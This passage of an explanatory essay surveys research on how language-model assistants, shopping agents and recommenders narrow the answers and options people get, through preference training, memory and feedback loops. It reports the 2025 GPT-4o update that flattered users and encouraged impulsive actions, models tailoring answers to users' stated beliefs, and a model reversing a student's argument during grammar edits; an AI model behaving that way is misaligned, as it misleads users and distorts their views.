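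*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether chatting makes people ask more one-sided questions. 115 Americans were randomly assigned to an ordinary search engine, a chatbot that gave its sources or one that didn't. Each person researched a controversial topic, such as whether to cancel student debt, and then wrote a short essay. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, with 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

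For each person, the researchers compared the share of queries that leaned towards their existing view with the share that leaned against it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave sources. The systems clearly differed, but people asked only three or four questions each, so the difference for either chatbot amounts to about half a question per person.

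The documents were balanced, so the slant began with the users. But the researchers had assigned people to the systems at random, so the chat format also contributed. Sharma and colleagues had expected something like this because earlier research on spoken search found that people use longer, more expressive queries in conversation, which leaves more room for their opinions.

Whichever system people used, their attitudes to the topic hardly changed and their essays were equally one-sided. Afterwards, everyone read one new article that supported their view and another that opposed it. On a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with the supporting article about 1.8 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points for search users. So the chatbot may have made people less receptive to an opposing article without changing their stated position.

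In a second experiment, with 213 people, users whose chatbot slanted its answers towards their own view asked even more one-sided questions. Slanted answers and one-sided questions can therefore reinforce each other.

These chatbots are now old, and a newer comparison found little difference in what people learn. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) had 194 people research a familiar debate, such as whether to ban bottled water, with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Afterwards, search users listed an average of 2.6 arguments they hadn't mentioned before and chatbot users 2.8, which wasn't a significant difference. Their scores for critical reasoning were almost identical. About two-thirds of each group kept the same attitude, while 18% of search users and 16% of chatbot users came to hold theirs more strongly.

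This result agrees with the earlier finding that attitudes hardly change. The study didn't measure the slant of people's questions, so it doesn't test whether chat still makes those questions more one-sided. The debates were also so familiar that many participants may have known most of the arguments already.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examines how people's search terms affect what they learn. It covers 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants, according to Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*. People often choose terms that reflect what they already believe, on Google as well as ChatGPT. An unbiased search engine can then lead them into an echo chamber just because of how they phrased the query, as Tulane University's *The silent force behind online echo chambers?* explains.

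A model can add to the slant by agreeing with an opinion in the question. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity. Some prompts stated a belief and asked whether it, or its opposite, was true. Others also asked for evidence for or against the belief. Each prompt had a matching prompt that stated the opposite belief, so a model that gave firm answers and ignored the user's belief would agree with it exactly half the time.

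Adas and colleagues conclude that the models adapted their answers to the framing, even on factual topics. Someone who asks only for evidence in favour of a view has chosen a one-sided answer, but the assistant is responsible for the narrowing if a user only mentions an opinion before asking a plain question and that opinion changes the answer.

Even when the user's wording narrows the results, the system can partly compensate. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that returned broader results than the question called for, and people who got these results were more willing to revise their beliefs. An assistant asked about the dangers of coffee, for example, could also mention its benefits.

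## Why different users get similar answers from language models

A profile makes an assistant's answers differ between users. Without a profile, a thousand couples who ask the assistant for a poem to read at their wedding may mostly get the same poem. They would probably have ended up with a wider variety of poems if they had asked their friends.

A language model that favours one wedding poem can affect far more weddings than a friend who does. Over a billion people use language models every week, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The leading models also learn from largely overlapping text with similar methods (*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, 2026), so switching to another company's assistant may not produce a very different answer.

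### How a common answer becomes a near-certain one

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict text from books and the web, so it gives a high probability to answers that people often write. A model with only this training, called a base model, should give common answers about as often as people do.

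Companies then train the base model further on people's judgements of which answers are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this preference training favours typical answers because the people doing the judging favour them too. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to take in. Leaving out random noise, the paper writes the reward for an answer as

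reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

The probability stands for how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. If α is zero, raters care only about quality.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but the more typical answer still tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both far too large to be due to chance.

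However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to prefer it. So the result is good evidence that raters prefer typical answers, but weaker evidence that they are biased.

Preference training looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model. A setting called β determines how heavily it penalises such moves. Among answers of equal quality, the best solution makes

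new probability proportional to (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution. Suppose a question has three equally good answers, A, B and C, which the base model gives 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 2, squaring these shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. A's new share is therefore 0.25 / 0.38, or about 66%.

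| γ | A | B | C | Entropy across users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 1.23 bits |
| 4 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.66 bits |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.05 bits |

In the last row, nearly everyone gets A, although no rater thought A was better than B or C. The same arithmetic applies to the feed that copied its own clicks, but preference training can concentrate answers on one option before anyone uses the model.

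The values of γ in the table are illustrative. The measured α can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. But some models behave much like the last row. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to vary its choice of digit but produced a 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state, they kept getting California and Texas.

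Researchers call this loss of diversity "mode collapse", after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu, who traced the loss to preference training. The earlier training on example answers had preserved diversity. After preference training, all of a model's answers to a question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. Some of this agreement is desirable, though, because the benchmark consists of factual questions.

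Preference training is one of several causes. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, reports that the fixed template marking who is speaking in a chat also makes answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at settings that add a lot of randomness. Similarity can also come from a particular batch of training text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the later stages of its training.

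Training does not always make answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, gave answers that were more varied than the data they were meant to match.

### Similar answers from different models

People using different models would still get some variety if each model's usual answers were different. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are. They collected 26,070 requests with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations and picked 100 of them, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They tested more than 70 models, with detailed results for 25, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They then converted the answers to vectors and measured their similarity. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers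 would score 1.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Some also shared phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both described a range of phone cases with the words "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, but they suggest that companies may use the same data or train their models on text that other models wrote.

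In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too weak a baseline. Any two metaphors about time share a subject, a format and some vocabulary, so they will score well above 0.2 even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They therefore compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers distinguished ideas. In the Hivemind data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

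Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. In data from 43 of the original models, the figure was 90.2%. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, about rivers and weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original data. Sharpening would produce this pattern of one dominant answer and many rare ones. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

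We can't tell from these figures whether the models are less varied than people. Writers have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and a thousand people might choose that metaphor just as often. Neither paper includes human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### When people write with a model

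Experiments on writing compare people who have a model with people who don't. In an early one, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produced less varied content. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises both studies. Something similar may be happening in science. A 2024 study by Hao and colleagues, cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, found that researchers who use AI publish more and get more citations, while science as a whole covers fewer topics.

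Those results come from older models, and they don't show how much depends on the way people use the models. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 didn't use it or used it only lightly, for example to look something up or get comments on a draft. The other 27 had it write much of the text.

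On a map that placed similar essays close together, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the rest. The light users' essays were spread out like those of people without AI. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

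The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model. People with no strong views about money may be more likely both to let the model write for them and to end up neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, although light users would dilute any effect.

A second test avoids this problem by comparing how students and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students had made small changes that took their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays towards more formal writing and more support for self-driving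 cars.

This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that America wasn't ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite.

If every essay moved the same distance in the same direction, the essays would be as different from one another as before, so a common shift doesn't necessarily reduce variety. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edited essays were also less diverse, and they illustrate this with two-dimensional maps. Such maps can mislead because they can omit much of the variation. In Schaeffer's data on metaphors, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of it. The change in meaning is therefore better established than the size of the fall in diversity. The models' edits were also final, whereas a student might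 have noticed the reversed argument and rejected it.

Abdulhai and colleagues found evidence outside the laboratory in peer reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers, one by a person and one that detection software classed as AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average. They focused less on a paper's clarity and importance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work. If reviewers increasingly rely on the same few models, more papers will have to meet the same criteria.

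### What shopping agents buy

The same tendency could affect which products people buy if they ask an assistant to choose for them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop that showed eight products on one page. The shop covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with listings based on real ones from Amazon. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made 1,000 choices per category, with the product positions shuffled each time.

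In some categories, a few products took most of the sales and others got none. No model ever bought the staplers from Amazon Basics or Arrow. A worse price or rating could explain this, so it doesn't prove a bias against those brands. The instructions also told the agent to choose what would suit "a typical person", which encourages it to pick the same product repeatedly.

The models didn't all buy the same products most often. Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. If a third of shoppers used each model, that watch would have about 32% of sales, so competition between models would spread demand a little. Updates can also change demand suddenly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model switched from favouring the bottom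 row of the page to the top.

In a further experiment, Allouah and colleagues randomly varied products' prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. They estimated that doubling a product's number of reviews would raise its chance of being selected from 10% to 13% with Claude, 14% with Gemini and 16% with GPT-4.1. Some of this effect is sensible, because a rating based on more reviews is more reliable. But popular products have more reviews, so the agents' choices would make them even more popular.

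Shopping agents also favour products that the shop itself endorses. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a "Recommended" label made every model it tested converge on the labelled item. If a shop's recommender gives such labels to best-sellers, an agent that follows the labels will pass on the recommender's popularity bias.

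When many shoppers use the same model, a seller only has to tailor its product descriptions to that model. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. On average, this raised the product's share of sales by 3 to 6 percentage points. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 22 points with GPT-4.1.

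These experiments had no human shoppers, so they can't show that agents concentrate sales more than people do. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* cites early studies in which models' choices were more uniform than people's, but it describes the effect on total demand as underexplored. The main experiment also used models that are no longer current. A later poster on the same project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again lists differences between models and a risk that sales will concentrate on a few sellers.

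### How this compares with popularity bias in recommenders

Popular items start with a similar advantage in both kinds of system. A best-selling record has more ratings for a recommender to learn from, and a famous poem appears more often in a language model's training text.

Both systems can then produce the leading option almost every time, even when its lead is only moderate. Preference training crowds out less common answers in roughly the way a short list crowded out the action films in Steck's example.

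A company can detect the problem more easily in a recommender system than in an assistant. A shop has a catalogue and a sales log, so it can count the products that it never recommends and give popular ones less weight based on their total sales. There is no such list of the poems an assistant could suggest. Researchers can pool many answers and see which options are missing from each, as Wang and colleagues did with PRISK, but an option that the model never gives anyone won't appear in the pool.

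Most recommenders also have a user profile, which at least partly counteracts the popularity bias. An assistant without one draws its answers from the same distribution for everyone who types the same words. In the terms used for the eight shoppers, D, the difference between people, is then zero. Answers can differ between users only by chance, and sharpening removes most of that variation.

### Personalisation as a cure for sameness

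Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that treating users differently should reduce the sameness that comes from treating them all alike. Companies usually combine many people's ratings into a single reward, designed for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everybody. Anyone in the minority on several such questions gets a model that suits them badly in several ways. Gârbacea also argues that the raters are mostly Western and educated, so a shared reward spreads their norms around the world. A model that learned each person's preferences would avoid both problems.

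The usual objection is that such a model narrows what each person gets. The example with answers A, B and C shows when this is true. Suppose 50% of people like A best, 30% like B best and 20% like C best. Each person asks the question many times, and we measure how much the answers vary.

| What the assistant does | One person's answers | Everyone's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone A | 0 bits | 0 bits |
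| Picks at random, 50/30/20 | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Gives each person their favourite | 0 bits | 1.49 bits |

If an assistant always answers A, personalising it restores all the collective diversity without reducing individual diversity, which was already zero. But personalising an assistant that already varies its answers removes all individual diversity without adding any collective diversity.

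How much variety a profile removes depends on how varied the answers would have been without it. If someone asks for one poem or one metaphor, a model without a profile may give the same one nearly every time, so a profile could hardly reduce the variety further. The objection to profiles is strong for advice, because people who ask for advice usually get a list, and in PRISK, lists written with a profile left out many more of the useful options than lists written without one.

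When Spotify replaced a list of popular podcasts with personalized recommendations, collective diversity rose and individual diversity fell. A language model without a user profile is in some ways like that list, so giving it a profile might change its answers in the same way.

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could create filter bubbles and fix people's values in place. As a safeguard, she proposes "bounded personalization", in which the model adapts to each user but follows safety rules that apply to everyone. Such rules could stop a model from helping a user do something dangerous, but they would do less to stop it from giving a short list of harmless job suggestions that omits the one the user would have liked best.

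Personalisation may also restore less variety than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the model learns what each individual prefers. Many of the differences Gârbacea describes are in style, such as how formal or technical an answer is. Giving users the same ideas in different styles does not make the ideas more varied.

A model may also have no information about a person except which group they belong to. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) prompted a model to answer 193 opinion questions as a member of a particular group. Without a group in the prompt, the model gave the same answer every time on 10 of the questions. That number rose to 17 when it answered as a liberal and 13 as a German, but fell to 7 for men and 6 for people from Latin America. An assistant that relied only on the group label could give liberals and conservatives different answers but give every liberal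 the same one, even though liberals disagree with one another about many things.

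## Whether assistants have feedback loops of their own

Most experiments on assistants test one answer or one session, but a recommender narrows over many rounds, because clicks on what it recommended determine what it recommends next. An assistant can narrow in this way only if its answers affect the data it later learns from, and the steps between its answers and that data differ from those in a recommender.

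| | Recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | Usually the service, by showing a list | Usually the user, by typing a request |
| What the company logs | Clicks, purchases, viewing time | The conversation, and sometimes a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| What the system learns | Numbers for each user and item | Notes about the user, and changes to a model that everyone shares |
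| How soon the output changes | Often within the same session | Notes: as early as the next message. Model: weeks or months |
| What it can show | Items in a catalogue | Anything the model can write |

The biggest difference from recommenders is that an assistant's user starts the exchange. Liu and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel near a venue rather than an "Instagrammable" one. A recommender would have to guess this preference from clicks, but the traveller can tell an assistant directly.

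### How a request protects the user

Suppose someone gets dinner ideas from an assistant. Their requests call for Italian food 60% of the time and Indian food 40% of the time. They cook 60% of the Italian dishes it suggests and 40% of the Indian ones, and the assistant remembers which dishes they cooked. Each new batch of suggestions follows the memory with weight w and the requests with weight 1 − w:

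Italian share of suggestions = w × (Italian share of dishes cooked last time) + (1 − w) × 60%

| Weight on memory (w) | Italian share after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

The last row shows the feed that copies its own clicks. In the other rows, the requests bring Indian food back in every round, so the memory exaggerates the user's main preference but can't completely determine the results. Real assistants store text rather than percentages, so only the pattern matters here.

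The protection weakens if the suggestions change the requests. A user who keeps getting Italian recipes may start asking for them more often, and the 60% in the formula then rises. Something like this happened in the second experiment by Sharma and colleagues, where people whose chatbot gave answers slanted towards their own view asked more one-sided questions. A request also protects only the options the user can think of. The student looking for extra income won't ask about tutoring if the idea hasn't occurred to them.

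### When a memory leads to more memories

Google's example of the traveller who likes coffee shops shows how a saved preference could reinforce itself. The assistant plans a tour of Australian coffee shops, and the traveller asks which of them open early. If the assistant then saves a note that this person plans trips around coffee, it will have two notes favouring coffee when the traveller asks about Japan. But the traveller might instead reply, "I'd like some beaches too", and the assistant could save that. Skipping a video gives a recommender much less information about what the person wanted instead.

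Researchers have observed several links in this loop separately. Experiments that varied only the memory have shown that memories change answers. The companies' documents describe how their products write new notes from conversations. Sharma's experiment shows that answers can change the next question, although it used a chatbot with deliberately slanted answers and no long-term memory. The evidence is weakest for the claim that notes become more exaggerated over time. It comes mainly from the small MirageBench pilot, in which models kept adding guesses to the profiles of invented users.

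Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in real users. That would require saving the assistant's stored memories of each person, along with their requests and its answers, for months, and giving a comparison group an assistant without memory. OpenAI has followed people on individual ChatGPT plans for six months, but for a different purpose. Six months after signing up, these users sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried about twice as many distinct tasks.

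This is some evidence that people don't settle into a single use. However, the number of tasks a person has ever tried can't fall. Someone who tries ten tasks in the first month, then two new ones in each of the next five months, would double their total even if they spent nearly all their time on the same two tasks. The figures also measure only what people ask for, and an assistant could give narrower answers to a wider range of requests.

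### When ratings train the next model

A slower feedback loop operates through the model that all users share. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

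OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used to score the model's answers during training. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.58. If they make up 60%, the flattering one wins by 0.74 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

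Before the release, OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions. User approval had also influenced the training, so the A/B test was a poor check on a model that had learned to please users. The launch process included no test for sycophancy that could have caught the problem.

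OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they can find out whether the advice was good. Session length had a similar flaw in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, because it kept rising while users got less and less out of each visit.

The episode shows most of one cycle of a feedback loop. Users rated answers, the ratings helped train a new model, and users responded well to the result. It's unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI suspects the changes had a combined effect. The company says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

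The update was withdrawn before the feedback loop could repeat. If the update had stayed, people would have rated its flattering answers, and those ratings could have made the next model even more flattering. People might also have tired of the flattery and started rating it lower, like the listener who gets bored with a song.

Unlike a memory, one user's rating can change the answers given to people who never rated anything, but it doesn't necessarily make everyone's answers alike. A sycophantic model tells two people who disagree that they are both right, so it can preserve the range of opinions across users while each person hears less disagreement.

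### When opinions return as training data

Models may also influence what people believe and write, and developers may then train new models on those people's text. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could eventually make a population settle on false beliefs. They call it lock-in when a set of beliefs becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade.

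Their mathematical model has a group of people and one language model, all estimating the same unknown number. In each round, every person takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the language model's latest estimate. The language model combines the estimates of all the people. It discounts each person's confidence by a factor λ₁, and each person discounts the language model's by a factor λ₂, where a factor of 1 means no discount.

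People mistakenly treat the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. Suppose there are 100 people, each with one unit of confidence. The model adds 0.12 of each person's confidence to its own, and each person then adds 0.12 of the model's to theirs. The model gains 100 × 0.12 = 12 units, and each person takes 0.12 × 12 = 1.44 units from it. Each further round trip multiplies the weight of these old opinions by 1.44 again, while new measurements always add the same amount, so the measurements soon have almost no influence.

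Qiu and colleagues prove that estimates never settle on the true value if

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and that they do settle on it otherwise. With 100 people, the loop needs factors of just over 0.1, which the paper describes as a fairly weak condition. But the result depends on the language model adding up everyone's confidence. If it averaged instead, λ₁ would be 1/100, and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the language model more than themselves. The paper accepts that trust may shrink as a group grows, since a poll of five million people can influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

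The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final belief will be. A hundred people who lock in a belief close to the average of their early measurements could be nearly right, though much too confident.

For one person with a personal assistant, the same formula requires λ₁ × λ₂ alone to exceed 1. If the person gives the assistant's view half its stated weight, the assistant would have to give the person's view more than double its stated weight. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalising models would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones and wouldn't by itself prevent lock-in.

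They also simulated the loop in natural language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with views on a controversial topic taken from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's views back to them. After many rounds, the group converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. On one topic, the average moved from about the middle to 0.9, where 1 is the extreme.

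Some convergence was almost inevitable, because the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more surprising, since a group that averaged its views would end up in the middle. But the same model simulated every person, so its biases could have caused the drift.

The third piece of evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, on a website that gave access to the models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in people's messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this collective diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

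They then looked for a change in the trend each time the website switched to a newer version of a model, since newer versions had learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. The other measures were less consistent, and at the latest GPT-3.5 switch only two of the six showed a significant downturn. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. Individual diversity appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but the effect was significant on only two, and the main measure wasn't one of them.

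An update changes many things besides the training data. A version that is better at coding may attract different requests, and one that avoids political questions may discourage people from asking them. Messages are also an imperfect record of beliefs, since a student who wants help with an essay on religion may not be religious. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell.

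The loop remains mostly a hypothesis. There is good evidence that models can influence opinions, and developers do train models on human text and ratings. Model-written text also gets into data that is supposed to come from people, as probably happened when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online. But nobody has traced an opinion from a model to its users and back into a later model.

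### Agents that don't wait for a request

Some newer assistants start the exchange themselves. OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, in September 2026. In December it extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. It can also monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next step while the user is away (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

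Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a similar agent called Muse in the US the same month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent can make suggestions unprompted and act on details a person mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or take account of friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reproduces a promotional image in which Muse offers to order costumes because Halloween is coming up.

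When an agent makes an unprompted suggestion, it has no current request to weigh against the profile, so in the dinner example w rises to 100%. Some protection remains if the user has given the agent a goal, such as getting fit, because the goal works as a standing request. But a goal set in September may no longer be what the person wants in December, so it can go out of date like any other stored fact.

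Both companies' agents ask for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. This can stop an unwanted order, but it does less to prevent narrowing. Someone who approves a menu for a dinner party hasn't seen the menus the agent didn't suggest. The exchange resembles a recommender's, since the system picks something and the user accepts or rejects it. If the agent stores each approval as a preference, it can record its own choices as the user's taste.

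*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent called Coco that has a complete loop of this kind. One part of Coco watches the user's screen, keeps notes about the user's work and decides whether to offer help. Coco treats an offer as a good decision if the user engages with it, and learns not to intervene in similar situations if the user rejects it.

Learning only from these reactions could make the agent offer less and less help. Each rejection makes it more cautious, and it gets no reactions to the offers it doesn't make, just as the recommender got no reactions to the documentaries it didn't show Ana. Coco therefore also looks back through its notes for moments when the person probably needed help, for example because they got stuck or kept repeating the same steps. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are only possible missed opportunities.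 The model that made the original decision also does this review, so it may repeat its errors.

In a week-long study with ten people, the assistant Coco's score for timing its offers of help rose from 0.199 to 0.515. An assistant scores higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, by offering help when people want it and staying quiet when they don't. This shows that an assistant can learn from reactions to its own behaviour within days. The study didn't measure how varied the help was, so it can't show whether such a feedback loop narrows what people get.

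Muse may also learn across users. According to Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which draws on Muse's internal instructions, the agent continuously updates its records of users and their contacts, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. If those insights affect other people's suggestions, Muse could use some people's behaviour to fill gaps in what it knows about others, much as a recommender does.

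### From chats to feeds and advertisements

Conversations with an assistant can also enter the feedback loop of an ordinary recommender. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI, the chatbot in its apps, to help choose the advertisements and recommendations in people's feeds, as Roytburg (2025) reported when Meta announced the change. Someone who asks the chatbot about tents for a single school trip might then see camping videos on Instagram. If they watch a few, the recommender gains more evidence of an interest in camping, partly produced by its own recommendations.

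A request protects the user in the conversation where they make it, but once it reaches a feed, it becomes one more piece of past behaviour. It may still be better evidence than a click, because the person chose the subject, and it could introduce something new into a repetitive feed. Whether such requests make feeds more or less varied overall is an open question, because no one has yet published measurements of how varied feeds are since Meta's change.

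Muse draws context from people's Facebook and Instagram profiles, according to Social Media Today. Instagram's recommender influences which recipe videos people see and save, so it can indirectly influence what Muse puts on a grocery list.

Meta says Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data on the private virtual computer where it runs, with the company's advertising systems. In the launch announcement, Meta makes no similar promise about the systems that choose posts for feeds. Constantin notes that only Meta's policy, not the technology, enforces the advertising promise, at least until Meta releases a planned version in which the company can't see the user's data. Meta can also use people's queries unless they turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Some of what people tell Muse may therefore help train the next model.

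Advertising in an assistant would affect the loop earlier. Liu and colleagues expect businesses to pay for a place in assistants' answers. They argue that position could matter even more there than in search results, because an assistant may mention only one or two options. They also warn that people may struggle to tell paid influence from advice when both come in the same voice. If someone buys a sponsored product and the assistant saves the purchase as a preference, the advertisement could keep influencing the assistant's suggestions long after the seller stops paying.

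## What reduces narrowing and what it costs

The failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another. Correcting for exposure makes a profile more accurate, and calibration keeps a viewer's minor interests from dropping out of a short list. Neither helps if the items on the list are near-duplicates, or if an assistant applies an accurate preference to the wrong request.

### Lists that repeat themselves less

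Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) avoids near-duplicates by building a list one item at a time. Each time, it adds the item with the highest value of

λ × (predicted score) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the most similar item already on the list)

*DIVERGE* (2026), a paper on getting varied answers from assistants that search documents, credits the method to Carbonell and Goldstein (1998). When λ is 1, it produces an ordinary top-k list. Lower values penalise repetition more.

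Ana's screen had room for two videos, and the stand-up show was in first place. Three other videos were candidates for second place. The similarity of two videos here is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

| Video | Score (λ = 1) | Similarity to stand-up show | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic comedy | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
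| Satirical documentary | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Nature documentary | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

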